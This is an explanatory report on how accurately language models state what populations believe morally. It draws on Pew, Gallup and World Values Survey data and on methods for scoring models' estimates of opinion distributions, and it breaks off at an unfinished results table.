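# How accurately language models report what people believe morally

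## What makes a claim about moral opinion true or false?

A report of moral opinion states what some group of people believes morally, such as "most Americans think affairs are wrong". Language models sometimes give such a report when a user asks them a moral question. The claim about Americans is factual, and pollsters have asked them about affairs, so researchers can check it without deciding whether affairs are wrong. They need to check carefully, because a sentence like "most people think this is wrong" leaves out much of what would make it true or false.

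Asked whether gambling is wrong, a model might answer that it is or that it isn't. Either reply is a first-order moral answer, meaning a statement about gambling itself, and it is correct if gambling really is as the model describes it.

A researcher might instead give the model a survey item. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 166 Survey 2025* (2026) asked 3,605 US adults whether they personally believe gambling is morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. If a model picks "not a moral issue", that is the model's own answer. Its content is still moral, but researchers treat it as data about the model, much as a pollster treats a respondent's answer. The data are sound if the model picks the same option when researchers repeat the question or shuffle the options.

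A language model might generate the claim that about three in ten Americans think gambling is morally wrong. This is a report of opinion, and it is correct because 29% of Pew's respondents chose that option in March 2025.

Any of these can be right while the others are wrong. Suppose that gambling is wrong. A model that says so has given the right moral answer, but if it adds that most Americans agree, it has made a false report. A model that reliably ticks "not a moral issue" has given the wrong moral answer, yet the tick accurately records how that model responds. A model could also quote the 29% exactly without settling whether gambling is wrong. Joseph Meaney, a Catholic bioethicist, made the general point that "what is right is not necessarily popular" about a later American poll in Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026*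 (2026).

Models give different answers about what is right and what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, among them GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short scenes in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by anyone from a stranger to a close relative. Each scene ended by asking whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would. When asked what is right, every model favored reporting almost regardless of the relationship, with a median reporting rate above 90%. When asked what people do, the models gave much lower rates, which varied widely with the crime and the relationship. The models' own decisions followed their answers about what is right, not their predictions about people. For instance, when the burglar was the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered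 that reporting was right but that people do not do it. The experiment does not test how well models report moral opinion, because it asked what people do rather than what they believe, but it is a good reason not to infer a model's view of other people from its own answer.

### What "most people think X is wrong" leaves out

A claim that most people think an act is wrong is true or false only relative to a population *P*, a date *t*, a survey question *q*, a set of answer options *O*, and a threshold θ for what counts as "most". Let *s*(*P*, *t*, *q*, *O*) be the share of *P* who choose "wrong" when asked *q* with options *O* at date *t*. The claim is true if *s* is greater than θ. Changing just one of these five can make a true claim false.

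Whether a claim about moral opinion is true depends most obviously on the **population** it describes. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 countries for Pew. Gambling is morally wrong according to 89% of adults in Indonesia, 71% in Italy and 29% in the United States. Groups within a country also differ. In the United States, 58% of women call viewing pornography wrong, compared with 47% of men.

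"People" with no qualifier is worse, because it can be read in at least two ways. In the median country of the 25 surveyed, 49% of people condemn gambling. But the median gives Sweden and India equal weight. Weighting by population would push the share well above half, because India (83%) and Indonesia (89%) are so populous. "Most people think gambling is wrong" is therefore true of the 25 countries' combined population but false of the median country.

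Whether a claim about moral opinion is true depends on the date, which is easy to overlook. A model trained on older text is especially likely to get this wrong. Evans and colleagues report that 59% of Kenyans called divorce morally wrong in 2013 and 30% did in 2025, so a model that still reports the older majority is wrong. Smaller shifts can matter too when the claim is more exact. Gallup, another American polling company, found in May 2018 that 69% of Americans considered gambling morally acceptable. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* puts the figure at 57% in May 2026, so the claim "More than two-thirds of Americans accept gambling" was true in 2018 but is false for 2026.

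Question wording can bias a poll, as Gallup warns, but one direct comparison on a moral question found very little effect. In May 2025, Pew Research Center asked one group of respondents about "homosexuality" and another about "homosexual behavior". The shares answering "morally wrong" were 39% and 41%. Both shares were below half, and sampling error alone could produce the gap. One pair of near-synonyms can't show that wording is harmless in general. A question about gambling one's rent money, for example, would presumably get a different answer from a question about gambling.

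**Answer options** affect the results far more. Gallup offers Americans two answers about a behavior, "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong", and Pew adds a third, "not a moral issue". The table gives the percentage of US adults choosing each answer, from Pew's surveys of March and May 2025 and Gallup's of May 2026.

| Behavior | Pew Research Center: acceptable | Pew: wrong | Pew: not a moral issue | Gallup: acceptable |
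|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 40 | 8 | 51 | 83 |
| Divorce | 31 | 23 | 45 | 74 |
| Gambling | 20 | 29 | 50 | 57 |
| The death penalty | 38 | 34 | 26 | 52 |
| Abortion | 21 | 47 | 31 | 49 |

The claim "Most Americans find gambling morally acceptable" is true if measured by Gallup's question and false if measured by Pew's. The same is true of similar claims about contraception, divorce and the death penalty. On abortion, Gallup found more people calling it acceptable (49%) than wrong (41%), while Pew found more than twice as many calling it wrong as acceptable.

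The polls were taken a year apart, and Gallup telephones people while Pew mostly surveys them online, so this isn't a clean experiment. The survey method can change answers. When Gallup asked Americans whether they had gambled in the past year, more said yes online than by telephone. But the 43-point difference on contraception is too large for the survey method to explain. More likely, people who would pick "not a moral issue" mostly say "acceptable" when they have only two choices. Pew's two uncritical answers add up to 91% for contraception and 70% for gambling. Gallup's figures for both fell by six to nine points during the year, so in spring 2025 they were closer to those sums than the figures in the table are. Gallup's interviewers can record "not a moral issue" if a respondent volunteers it, but hardly anyone does. Gallup (2026) put the share at 0% for changing one's gender.

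The truth of a claim about what most people believe also depends on the **threshold** for "most". If "most" means more than half, the claim that most people think gambling is wrong is narrowly false in Argentina, where 49% call it wrong, and borderline in South Africa, where 50% do. Ordinary speakers may set the threshold higher. *Most vs More Than Half* summarizes experiments in which people used "more than half" as if its cutoff were 50% and "most" as if its cutoff were higher. Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues found in *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent* that the cutoff also varies from person to person. Sampling error adds further uncertainty when a result is close to the threshold. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of four points, so its 52% for the death penalty is compatible with a true figure below half.

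Some claims are true almost regardless of the country, the question wording or the meaning of "most." At least half of adults in each of the 25 countries call extramarital affairs wrong, and in the United States both Pew's question and Gallup's produce large majorities. A model's claim that "most people think affairs are wrong" is therefore well supported, unless it is made about France (53%) to someone who takes "most" to mean much more than half.

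### Why a model might report opinion instead of giving a verdict

A report of moral opinion, such as "many people consider gambling wrong", sounds neutral because it doesn't commit the speaker to any view about gambling. A reader who doubts the report can check it against a poll, but a poll can't settle whether gambling is wrong.

Developers have their own reasons to favor neutrality. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, and to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, tells its models to default to objectivity and not to steer users with an agenda. Neither company instructs its models to answer moral questions with polls, but reporting opinion fits rules like these well. But Anthropic also wants Claude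 to share its real assessment of hard moral dilemmas, and it calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

A model has to judge whether a moral consensus exists before it can follow Anthropic's rule about consensus. Its estimate of public opinion therefore affects the reply even when the reply never mentions what anyone thinks. If the model wrongly treats a question as settled, it may give one side where it should have given two. A later section discusses whether a report of opinion can properly replace a moral answer.

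### How a model can state a percentage it never looked up

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. In post-training, they train it to act as an assistant, using example conversations and ratings that reward some answers over others.

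Neither stage gives the model a table of poll results to consult. When a user asks what share of Americans think gambling is wrong, the text that normally follows such a question contains a percentage, so the model produces a percentage. If the training text repeated Pew's 29% often enough, the model may reproduce it. If the figure appeared once, or never, the model can still produce a number that looks just as good. (An assistant that searches the web and quotes the survey it found is in a different position, since it has looked the figure up.)

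In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that a base model should be wrong about arbitrary facts like this at least as often as the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is based on an old statistical estimate called Good–Turing, which the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) explains. The fraction of a sample made up of things seen only once is roughly the chance that the next thing will be one the sample does not contain.

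Many survey figures, like birthdays, probably appear in very few documents, but they are easier to estimate from related facts. Somebody who had never seen the Kenyan figure for gambling could make a decent guess from what they knew about religion in Kenya and opinion in Nigeria, and a model may be able to do the same. So a percentage that a model didn't look up is an estimate of unknown quality, which may be quite good.

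The model often fails to mark a figure as an estimate. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so training toward high scores favors guessing. Human ratings can have the same effect, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. Invented figures are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

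### Four faults

The simplest error is a wrong figure. An estimate that 45% of Americans call gambling morally wrong is 16 points too high by Pew's count, though it correctly implies that most Americans don't call it wrong.

Reporting the wrong majority is a different failure, and the size of the numerical error is a poor guide to it. If a model put Argentine disapproval of gambling at 51% instead of 49%, it would be only two points off but would report a minority as a majority. For someone who wants to know what a society generally accepts, that may be a worse mistake than the 16-point error.

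If a model says "most people think gambling is wrong" without specifying which people, the claim is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Readers will probably assume it refers to their own country, so an Indonesian reader would form a true belief and an American reader a false one.

A claim that happens to be true but has no evidence behind it is the hardest fault to see. "Most Kenyans think gambling is wrong" is correct, at 61%, so it would pass a comparison with the survey, but the comparison cannot show whether the model had any information about Kenya. Vague quantifiers make it easier for unsupported claims to go unnoticed. Shape of Code, a software engineering blog, summarizes a study in which writers backed "more than half" with data in 80% of cases and "most" in only 19%. Asking the same question about many populations can expose the problem. A model that answered "most people there think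 gambling is wrong" for every country in Pew's survey would be right about Kenya and nine others without having information about any of them.

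## What do surveys show about people's moral views?

To detect whether a model makes the same claim about every country, researchers need a survey that asked people in many countries the same moral question. Only a few projects run such surveys, and their questions differ so much from one project to another that the same person could appear tolerant in one survey and disapproving in another.

### The surveys that ask moral questions

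The largest survey of people's moral views is the World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists have repeated in waves since 1981. Interviewers name acts and ask how far each can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The European Values Study (EVS), a sister project, uses the same scale in Europe. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* includes items on homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, suicide, casual sex, political violence and the death penalty. Unlike the Pew and Gallup polls described below, it also covers everyday dishonesty, such as taking bribes, cheating on taxes and dodging fares.

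The last complete round of the two projects ran from 2017 to 2022, with a late addition from India in 2023. It surveyed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The next round is unfinished. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, which runs the American part, says in *World Values Survey* that the eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026. Alexander (2022) gives the end of 2028 instead in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, a project page that now includes a final report on the South African fieldwork of late 2024. In Europe, the first country began interviewing in December 2025, and others are expected to start as late as 2027, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025). For now, World Values Survey data covering many countries are mostly four to nine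 years old.

Pew Research Center has newer figures, from 2025, on nine behaviors in 25 countries. Its survey offered three answer options, and in most countries interviewers also recorded "depends on the situation" if a respondent volunteered it.

Gallup covers only the United States, but it has asked its two-option question every year since 2001 and now includes 20 behaviors. In May 2026, the share of Americans who called a behavior morally acceptable was 62% for gay or lesbian relations, 58% for having a baby outside marriage, and 38% for changing one's gender. These national figures combine groups with very different views. Gallup found that Democrats were 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call abortion morally acceptable, while Republicans were 43 points more likely to call the death penalty acceptable.

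The International Social Survey Programme changes its topic each year. Respondents to its religion questionnaire, last used in 2018, rate acts such as extramarital sex as always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. It is the only one of these surveys whose options include degrees of wrongness. New moral data from it will not come soon, since GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme* lists social networks as the topic for 2027.

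### What people in 25 countries condemn

The table summarizes the country figures that Evans and colleagues published for Pew in March 2026. Each percentage is the share of adults who call the behavior morally unacceptable, or "morally wrong" in the American version. The last column gives the number of countries where more than half of adults give that answer.

| Behavior | Median country | Lowest | Highest | United States | Countries with a majority |
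|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 77 | 53 (France) | 92 (Indonesia, Turkey) | 90 | 25 |
| Using marijuana | 52 | 19 (Canada) | 91 (Indonesia) | 23 | 14 |
| Gambling | 49 | 27 (Canada) | 89 (Indonesia) | 29 | 10 |
| Viewing pornography (24 countries) | 49 | 20 (Japan) | 85 (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 52 | 11 |
| Having an abortion | 32 | 5 (Sweden) | 93 (Indonesia) | 47 | 9 |
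| Homosexuality | 28 | 5 (Germany, Sweden) | 96 (Nigeria) | 39 | 6 |
| Drinking alcohol | 24 | 7 (Australia, Sweden) | 83 (Indonesia) | 16 | 5 |
| Getting a divorce | 12 | 4 (Sweden) | 65 (India) | 23 | 2 |
| Using contraceptives | 8 | 1 (Sweden) | 48 (India) | 8 | 0 |

Affairs are the only behavior that a majority condemns in every country surveyed, and contraception is the only one that no country's majority condemns. The share of people who condemn homosexuality varies the most, from 5% to 96%.

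A country's reputation as liberal or conservative is a poor guide to its views on a particular issue. Sweden has the lowest or joint lowest disapproval on five of the nine behaviors, yet 59% of Swedes call marijuana use unacceptable, compared with 23% of Americans. More Japanese adults condemn marijuana (70%) than affairs (65%), and more Italians condemn gambling (71%) than affairs (67%).

Moral views also differ widely between groups within a country. In Israel, 47% of adults call homosexuality unacceptable, but Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) puts the share at 75% among Muslims and 40% among Jews. Greek men are twice as likely as Greek women to condemn it (40% versus 20%). In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education condemn marijuana, compared with 39% of those with one. People who share a religion can also hold different views in different countries. In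 Indonesia, 93% of Muslims call abortion unacceptable, but only a third of Muslims in Israel do.

Older people are usually stricter, but affairs are an exception. In Canada, 85% of adults under 40 condemn them, compared with 73% of those aged 40 and over.

### How opinion has moved

Pew also asked about seven of these behaviors in 2013, and 22 countries took part in both surveys. Views on divorce changed most clearly. Disapproval fell in half of those countries. It roughly halved in Kenya, the largest drop, and fell by about 10 points in Indonesia and Mexico. In India it rose from 53% to 65%, largely because more women now disapprove. Disapproval of homosexuality and abortion also fell in several countries.

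Americans have recently become less accepting on some moral questions. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who called homosexual behavior wrong rose from 34% in December 2017 to 41% in May 2025. Over roughly the same period, disapproval of abortion hardly changed (48% and 47%). Gallup found that acceptance of gay and lesbian relations in 2026 was the lowest since 2016. Moral acceptance of the death penalty has fallen further over a longer period, from 71% of Americans in 2006 to 52% in 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable*. A language model's estimate of how many Americans accept gay relations today would therefore be too high if it were based on the assumption that Americans grow steadily more permissive.

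Some comparisons with 2013 are less reliable because Pew has since changed how it interviews people in six countries. It moved from telephone to mostly online surveys in the United States and Australia, and from face-to-face to telephone interviews in Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland. Part of any change in these countries' results may come from the new method. Pew lists no such switch for Kenya or India, where the results changed a lot.

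### Do most people in these countries think homosexuality is wrong?

In the median country, 28% of people call homosexuality unacceptable. Majorities do so in only six of the 25 countries surveyed: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey.

Counting people gives a different result, as it did for gambling. The 25 countries have about 3.6 billion residents, according to the 2025 figures in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Multiplying each country's population by the share who disapprove gives 864 million people in India, 266 million in Indonesia, 228 million in Nigeria, 135 million in the United States and 370 million in the other 21 countries. The total is 1.86 billion, or 52% of the residents.

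That calculation assigns adults' opinions to children, whom Pew did not interview. Counting only adults lowers the result to just under 50%, mainly because children make up almost half the population of Nigeria, where disapproval is highest.

India affects the overall figure most because it has about 41% of the 25 countries' residents. Without India, disapproval across the other 24 countries is 47%. India's figure is unusually uncertain because 14% of Indian respondents gave no answer about homosexuality. Excluding them raises Indian disapproval from 59% to 69%, and raises the figure for adults in all 25 countries above 53%. So the claim that "most people in these countries think homosexuality is wrong" is too close to call if it refers to individual adults, and false if it refers to the typical country.

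Pew's data can't settle the question for the whole world because the 25 countries surveyed hold less than half of the world's people. Pew did not survey China, which has 17.2% of the world's population according to Wikipedia's *List of countries and dependencies by population*.

Journalists sometimes confuse the figure for the median country with the share of all people. Marijuana Moment, a cannabis news site, reported that 52% of people polled in the 25 countries called using cannabis immoral, but that is the figure for the median country. Weighted by population, about 67% disapprove, so the site correctly reported a majority but understated it by about 15 points. A model trained on such articles could make the same mistake.

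### What "not a moral issue" and "it depends" mean

Someone who says that gambling is not a moral issue rejects the claim that it is morally wrong, but doesn't necessarily approve of it. They may think it foolish or none of their business. Adding these people to those who chose "acceptable" is a reasonable way to count people who do not condemn a practice, but reporting the total as the share who find it acceptable is misleading.

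Hotspots Magazine's *Pew study finds 39% of Americans say being gay is morally wrong* (2026) wrongly reported that more than 90% of people in Sweden, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands say homosexuality is morally acceptable. The shares who chose that answer were 67%, 56%, 62% and 71%, respectively. All four exceed 90% only when people who answered "not a moral issue" are included.

The split between the two tolerant answers, "acceptable" and "not a moral issue", also seems unstable. The share of Americans who called drinking alcohol acceptable fell from 31% in 2017 to 21% in 2022, then rose to 29% in 2025. The share who called it "not a moral issue" rose from 55% to 62%, then fell back to 55%. Over the same years, the share who called it wrong stayed between 13% and 16%. Many people probably hold a view that fits either tolerant answer, since it seems unlikely that a tenth of the country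 stopped approving of alcohol and then started again. Asking a model to estimate the share who say "wrong" is therefore a fairer test than asking it to estimate how the rest divide.

"It depends" answers make survey results harder to interpret on abortion than on any other issue. In Israel, 40% called abortion unacceptable, 31% chose one of the two tolerant answers, and 26% volunteered that it depends on the situation. In Poland, 20% volunteered that answer. "Most Israelis don't think abortion is wrong" is true if it means that most did not choose "unacceptable", but fewer than a third gave a tolerant answer. Pew did not record "it depends" in the United States or Australia, so people there who felt that way had to choose another answer or skip the question.

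### How far the figures can be off

Some survey error comes from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is at most 0.98/√*n*, which is about 3 points for the 1,000 or so people Pew interviewed in most countries. Weighting and clustered samples make it larger. If a model puts South Korean disapproval of homosexuality at 54% and Pew found 56%, the difference is within the margin of error, so we can't tell from the survey whether the model is wrong.

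Margins of error are much wider for small groups. Pew's May 2025 survey included 183 American Jews, but after weighting, their answers were only as informative as those of 66 randomly chosen people, so the margin was 12 points. Apparent changes within groups can also be due to chance. Gallup reported that acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points among independents in a single year while rising by 12 among Republicans. With 20 behaviors and three political groups, Gallup can make 60 such comparisons a year, and about three would look statistically significant by chance even if nobody had changed their mind.

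The margin of error also doesn't account for people who never take part. Pew recruits its American panel by mail, and only 11% of those it contacts answer the first survey. Some of those who answer then decline to join, drop out later or skip a particular questionnaire, which leaves a cumulative response rate of 3%. Pew corrects for this by weighting the answers to match the population on age, education, race, religion, party and other traits. This works if people who respond think like people with the same traits who don't respond, but nobody can fully check that for moral opinions.

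Interview method is harder to correct for because it varies from country to country. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries and visited them in 10, while the American and Australian surveys were mostly online. People tend to give a live interviewer the answers they think are respectable. In six countries, most people disapproved of homosexuality, and all of these except South Korea had face-to-face interviews, so the method could explain some of the difference between them and the other countries. But it is unlikely to explain most of it, because interviewers also visited people in Argentina, where 19% disapproved, and Mexico, where 24% did.

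The Nigerian figure of 96% could still be too high, since a Nigerian who accepts homosexuality has good reason not to tell a stranger. In India, 14% gave no answer on homosexuality, compared with 3% on affairs and 2% on gambling. This hints at similar reluctance, though those who didn't answer may have had no opinion.

The method can also change between rounds of the same survey. FORS's *EVS in a nutshell* reports that the Swiss part of the European Values Study used both in-person visits and online questionnaires in 2017 but is online only in 2026. Any comparison of Swiss moral opinion between those years will therefore be partly a comparison of methods.

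Translation also makes the results less certain. The WVS trains its translators and aims for "conceptual equivalence", according to WVS Indonesia, and its South African interviewers worked in seven languages. But a word such as "justifiable" may be an everyday term in one language and a legal or philosophical one in another. Pew's wording varies even in English, since Americans could answer "morally wrong" where Britons were offered "morally unacceptable".

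### Why an average of 4 doesn't reveal a majority

Researchers often summarize responses on the WVS scale by their mean score. Very different populations can have the same mean, so a mean of 4 out of 10 doesn't imply that most people moderately disapprove.

Countries with the same mean answer can have very different distributions of moral views. Suppose that everyone in one country answers 4, where 1 means the act is never justifiable. In a second country, two-thirds answer 1 and one-third answer 10. In a third, 40% answer 1 and 60% answer 6. All three means are 4, but two-thirds of people in the second country say the act is never justifiable, while nobody in the first does. In the third, most people are on the justifiable side of the midpoint.

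The third case has the largest share of people answering 6 or higher that a mean of 4 allows. If a share *p* of people answer 6 or higher and everyone else answers at least 1, the mean is at least 1 + 5*p*. A mean of 4 therefore allows *p* to be anything from 0 to 60%. A model that reports an average of 4 as "most people there think this is wrong" may be right, but confirming that requires the full distribution of answers.

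Even with the full distribution, someone has to decide which scores count as "wrong". Napi.hu's *Évről évre liberálisabbak az európaiak egy rangos kutatás szerint*, a Hungarian news article on the WVS results, reported that nearly a fifth of Poles find abortion acceptable and four-fifths oppose it. Pew found in 2025 that 32% of Poles call abortion unacceptable. Polish opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but the gap of almost 50 points in opposition more likely comes from counting everyone with a middle score as an opponent.

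## How is a model's picture of public opinion drawn out and scored?

Pew can find out what share of Americans call gambling wrong by asking them and counting the answers. Researchers have several ways of turning a language model's output into an estimate of that share, and two of them can give different results for the same model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tried two methods on three models and found that the methods disagreed about a group's most common answer on 37% of World Values Survey questions.

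### From answer letters to percentages

Many studies calculate the percentage for each answer from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), without having it write out an answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The researcher writes out the question, lists the options under letters and ends with "Answer:". The researcher then looks up the probabilities of the letters, ignores all other tokens, and scales the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. With two options, if A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.1, the result is 75% for A and 25% for B.

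These percentages look like survey results, but they may have little to do with the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, and all the models had a marked bias toward the letter A, whatever answer it stood for. To cancel this out, the researchers averaged each model's results over different orderings of the options. The base models' percentages then came out nearly equal whatever the question, although Americans' real answers to some of the questions are very lopsided. (Most people have not given birth in the past year.)

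With post-trained models, the letter probabilities may not match what the model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put 414 Pew opinion questions to six such models and compared the most probable letter with the written answer. The two differed on 66% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals explained many but not all of the mismatches. When the prompt included a sample question answered "C", the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time.

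In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) used a version of the method that avoids letters. They took a sentence such as "In Kenya, gambling is morally good", swapped in "morally bad", and measured how much more probable one ending was than the other. They did this with five pairs of opposite phrases.

If the prompt doesn't mention a population, the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters measure its own answer. Comparing them with a survey shows whose views the model's answers resemble. A model's own answers could closely match the views of American Democrats even if it gives bad estimates of what Democrats think.

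### Many answers or one estimate

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Models usually pick each token partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is, so a model can answer "wrong" on one run and "acceptable" on the next. But the answers often vary very little, and any variation needn't reflect disagreement among people. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B named only two different places when asked 300 times for one travel destination, but 35 when asked once for the whole distribution.

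Researchers can add variety by assigning the model a part to play, such as a conservative white woman, and adding up the answers from many such respondents, a method called emulation. In estimation, they instead ask the model what percentage of conservative white women would choose each option.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared role-play with direct estimation, using GPT-4o mini and 84 questions about US policy. They divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group, then asked it once to estimate what percentage of the group would give each answer. The estimate was closer to the real distribution than the role-played answers were in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The role-played answers were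 much too similar to one another, while the estimates were slightly too spread out.

Only estimation directly tests how accurately a model reports moral opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot whether most Kenyans think gambling is wrong wants a statement about Kenyans, and an estimate is a numerical version of that. Emulation tests whether a model can stand in for survey respondents, which is useful to know if you want to try out a questionnaire cheaply. Even estimation is a slightly artificial test, because a model that gives accurate percentages when a researcher asks for them may still use "most people" inaccurately in conversation.

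### Measuring the distance between two sets of shares

To score an estimate, researchers need a measure of how far it is from the survey. Suppose a question has *K* options, and let *H*(*j*) be the share of people who choose option *j* and *M*(*j*) the model's figure for that share. The total variation distance is

TVD = ½ Σ |*M*(*j*) − *H*(*j*)|

where the sum runs over all *K* options. It is the fraction of people whom the model puts in the wrong category. The half is there because each misplaced person counts twice, once as missing from the right category and once as extra in the wrong one. The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

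Total variation distance doesn't account for how far a misplaced answer is from the correct one. Suppose 40% of a country's people say an act is always wrong, 30% say almost always, 20% say only sometimes and 10% say it is not wrong at all. One model puts 20% of the population in "almost always" when they belong in "always". Another puts the same 20% in "not wrong at all". Both models have a distance of 0.20, but the second is much more misleading.

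The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes this into account by multiplying the share of people misplaced by the number of steps they would have to move. To calculate it, let *F* be the running total of the shares up to option *j*, and add up the gaps between the two running totals:

*W* = Σ |*F*ₘ(*j*) − *F*ₕ(*j*)|, for *j* from 1 to *K* − 1

The first model scores 0.20 and the second 0.60. Some researchers divide the result by *K* − 1 so that it can't exceed 1, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. The measure also requires options with a natural order. "Not a moral issue" doesn't clearly belong between "acceptable" and "wrong", although Mohammadi and colleagues put it there by scoring it 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

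To interpret either distance, you need to know how hard the question was. A guess that gave every option an equal share would have a total variation distance of about 0.17 on Pew's American gambling question, where opinion is divided, and about 0.57 on the question about affairs, which 90% of Americans call wrong.

This can make a model look knowledgeable about countries it has hardly encountered. Liu and colleagues had OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, state percentages in response to a prompt that named no country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how well they matched. Mongolia came second, although the model's training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, so flat percentages fit them well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found the same effect in letter probabilities, where the groups that models seemed to represent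 best were those whose answers were most evenly spread.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, therefore built the equal-shares guess into their score:

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD of the model ÷ TVD of equal shares)

A perfect model scores 100, and a guesser that gives every answer an equal share scores 0. The score divides by the equal-shares distance averaged over a whole dataset, because that distance can be zero for a single question. The study tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which ranged from moral dilemmas to economic games. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41, and ten models scored below zero. The study also found that post-training helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt where opinion is divided. If that holds for moral surveys, post-training should improve estimates of opinion on affairs, which most people agree about, and worsen them on gambling, which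 divides people.

### Describing opinion and reproducing it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked why the methods give such different results in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five models questions about American opinion, questions from international surveys, and questions about how likely people were to read particular books. They took each model's figures from 30 answers it wrote in a single response and from percentages it stated directly. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, they also used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

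Every model was most accurate when it stated percentages. GPT-4's average total variation distance was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers and 0.550 when the researchers read its letter probabilities. Giving every answer an equal percentage would have scored 0.363, which is better than the letter probabilities. Across the five models, errors were between 9% and 44% larger when the model wrote out 30 answers than when it stated percentages. Part of that gap is due to chance, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

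An experiment with a biased coin helps explain the poor result for letter probabilities. The researchers told a model how often the coin came up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were often far from the ones it had been given. It was much closer when it stated the probability or wrote out 30 flips. A model can therefore have the right figure available and still fail to give each answer at the right rate.

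Meister and colleagues also had people guess the percentages on the American questions and the book questions. Their guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated shares. The researchers did not find GPT-4's smaller distance very encouraging, since nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about what others think.

Liu and colleagues object that the percentages a model states show what it knows about a group, but not how it will behave when it answers as a member of that group. This matters for simulating respondents. It doesn't count against using estimation to test reports of opinion, because when someone asks a model what share of Mongolians condemn gambling, the percentage it states is the behavior being tested.

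They also compared each method's top answer with the survey's top answer, giving partial credit for near misses. Stated percentages scored 0.81, 0.79 and 0.77 for the three models, and letter probabilities scored 0.80, 0.81 and 0.75. So asking for percentages did not make the models noticeably better at identifying the most common view. It mainly gave a more realistic spread of answers, because letter probabilities pile up on one or two options. A method that greatly improves a model's distance score may therefore do little to make its claims about what most people think more accurate.

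### Base models emulate, post-trained models estimate

Most of these comparisons use post-trained models. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, suspected that this was why some researchers report promising simulations of public opinion and others report failures. They tested three pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 59 four-option questions from a Pew survey of September 2019. The questions were about economic inequality, not whether anything is morally wrong. The models had to match the answers of Americans in general and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

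For emulation, each model answered each question 100 times in free text, without seeing the answer options. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already said, for instance, that they were a Democrat. The researchers told the post-trained models to answer as such a person. Another language model then sorted the answers into Pew's four categories. For estimation, the post-trained models returned percentages adding up to 100. The base models completed a half-written list of percentages several times, and the researchers averaged the results.

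The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey across the seven populations. Lower is better, and equal shares would score 0.271.

| Model | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
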